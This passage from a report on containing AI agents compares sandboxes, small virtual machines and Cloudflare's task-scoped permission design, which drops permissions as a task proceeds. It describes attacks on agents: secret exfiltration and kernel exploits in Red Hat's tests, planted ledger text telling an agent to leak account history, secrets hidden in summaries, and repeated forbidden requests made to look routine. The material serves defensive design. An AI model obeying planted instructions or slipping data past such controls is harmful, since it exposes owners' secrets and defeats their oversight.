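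The evidence for Sandlock's security is much thinner than the evidence for seL4's. Wang and Zheng ran ten checks, such as whether a command could read a forbidden file, and Sandlock behaved as the policy required in all ten. They have no proof, assume that the Linux kernel is sound, and recommend small virtual machines when hostile customers share a computer. None of the five mechanisms in the table has a proof of isolation comparable to seL4's.

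In July 2026, Red Hat engineers tested the effects of using a sandbox or a virtual machine alone. They ran the same coding agent in three arrangements and attacked each arrangement twice. The first attack tried to send secrets to an outside server, and the second exploited a recent flaw in the Linux kernel.

| Arrangement | Sending secrets out | Kernel exploit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenShell, a process sandbox with a network filter | blocked | host compromised |
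| Kata Containers, small virtual machines | secrets leaked | blocked |
| Both together | blocked | blocked |

Testing two attacks is not enough to show that the combination is safe, and Red Hat sells the virtual-machine product. But the result follows from the designs, because the sandbox depends on the kernel it shares with the agent, and the virtual machine lets any network traffic through.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

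Companies that run many agents also need to decide what each one may do. In *The Agent Access Model*, Silverlock proposes a general design for this on behalf of Cloudflare, a network and security company. The design gives permissions to a single task instead of to an agent, and removes some of them as the task proceeds. Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with a company's ledgers each night.

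1. Somebody approves a template for the task once. It names the report, two ledgers, a support operation for exceptions, and one channel for a summary.
2. When a run starts, the system grants only those permissions in the template that the person behind the task also has. They expire after ten minutes.
3. When the agent requests the report, the system holds back the response. It first removes access to the processor and the support operation, and waits until every checkpoint confirms the change.
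4. The agent then receives the report and reads the ledgers. If text planted in a ledger tells it to attach the account history to a support case, the request fails.

Silverlock calls the third step the Trust Ratchet. It resembles Schneider's monitor that forbids sending messages after reading a file, but an owner can specify exactly which permissions disappear. The summary can contain only a status and numbers, so the agent has little room to hide a secret in it. Not even an administrator can restore a removed permission during the run. Work that needs that permission has to start again as a new task.

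If one checkpoint fails to confirm a change, the agent gets no data, so a fault in the control system can stop legitimate work. Coarse rules will also block harmless actions. Silverlock offers a reference architecture with no proof and no measurements of delay or lost work. The parts it requires resemble services that Cloudflare sells.

It also doesn't solve the problem of agents that serve several users. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, an agent that has read them for Alice may reveal them when Bob asks a question. Restricting the agent to what both are allowed to see prevents the leak but makes the agent less useful. Silverlock says that nobody can yet be confident of building a complete solution.

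### Who writes the policy

Each of these designs needs someone to decide what to permit. In LionsOS, that is the system's designer; in Capsicum, each program's author; and in Sandlock, the developer who runs the agent. Cloudflare's templates reduce the work because a company needs one for each kind of task rather than each run. A language model can also write the rules, as in NOMOS and ToolFence.

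An owner can instead ask a person to approve each action. Silverlock argues that people soon approve requests without reading them because almost all are harmless, and cites User Account Control, the Windows feature that asked users to confirm many routine changes. The argument is plausible but rests on that comparison, not on measurements of people supervising agents.

If the maintenance agent asks for approval 40 times each working day, its supervisor sees 10,000 requests in a 250-day working year. If one of them is harmful, a supervisor who approves everything is right 99.99% of the time and still lets the harmful one through. A gate could approve routine payments under fixed rules and leave the supervisor perhaps one unusual request a week. Even when warnings are rare, supervisors need a clear rule for acting on them, as the June alert at OpenAI showed.

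Permissions also tend to grow. Silverlock notes that administrators may grant too much to avoid support requests, since people complain about blocked tasks but rarely notice unnecessary permissions. It proposes comparing each template with records of what agents did. If many successful runs never used a permission, the system suggests removing it. If a refusal keeps causing legitimate tasks to fail, the system may suggest allowing the action.

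Both suggestions can be wrong. The unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency, for example to switch to a backup pump, and an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Silverlock therefore requires a person to review every change and applies changes only to future tasks. People may approve these changes without reading them, as they do with other approval requests, but there would be far fewer to review.

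At the maintenance site, the agent's authority is most likely to grow through exceptions. If an urgent pump repair costs 6,200 euros and the daily limit is 5,000, the owner might raise the limit to 10,000 and forget to lower it again. The gate's proof would still be valid, but the agent could lose twice as much in a day. With purses, the owner could leave the daily limit alone and create a separate purse of 6,200 euros that can pay only the repair company. This exception ends when the money is spent, so nobody has to remember to end it.
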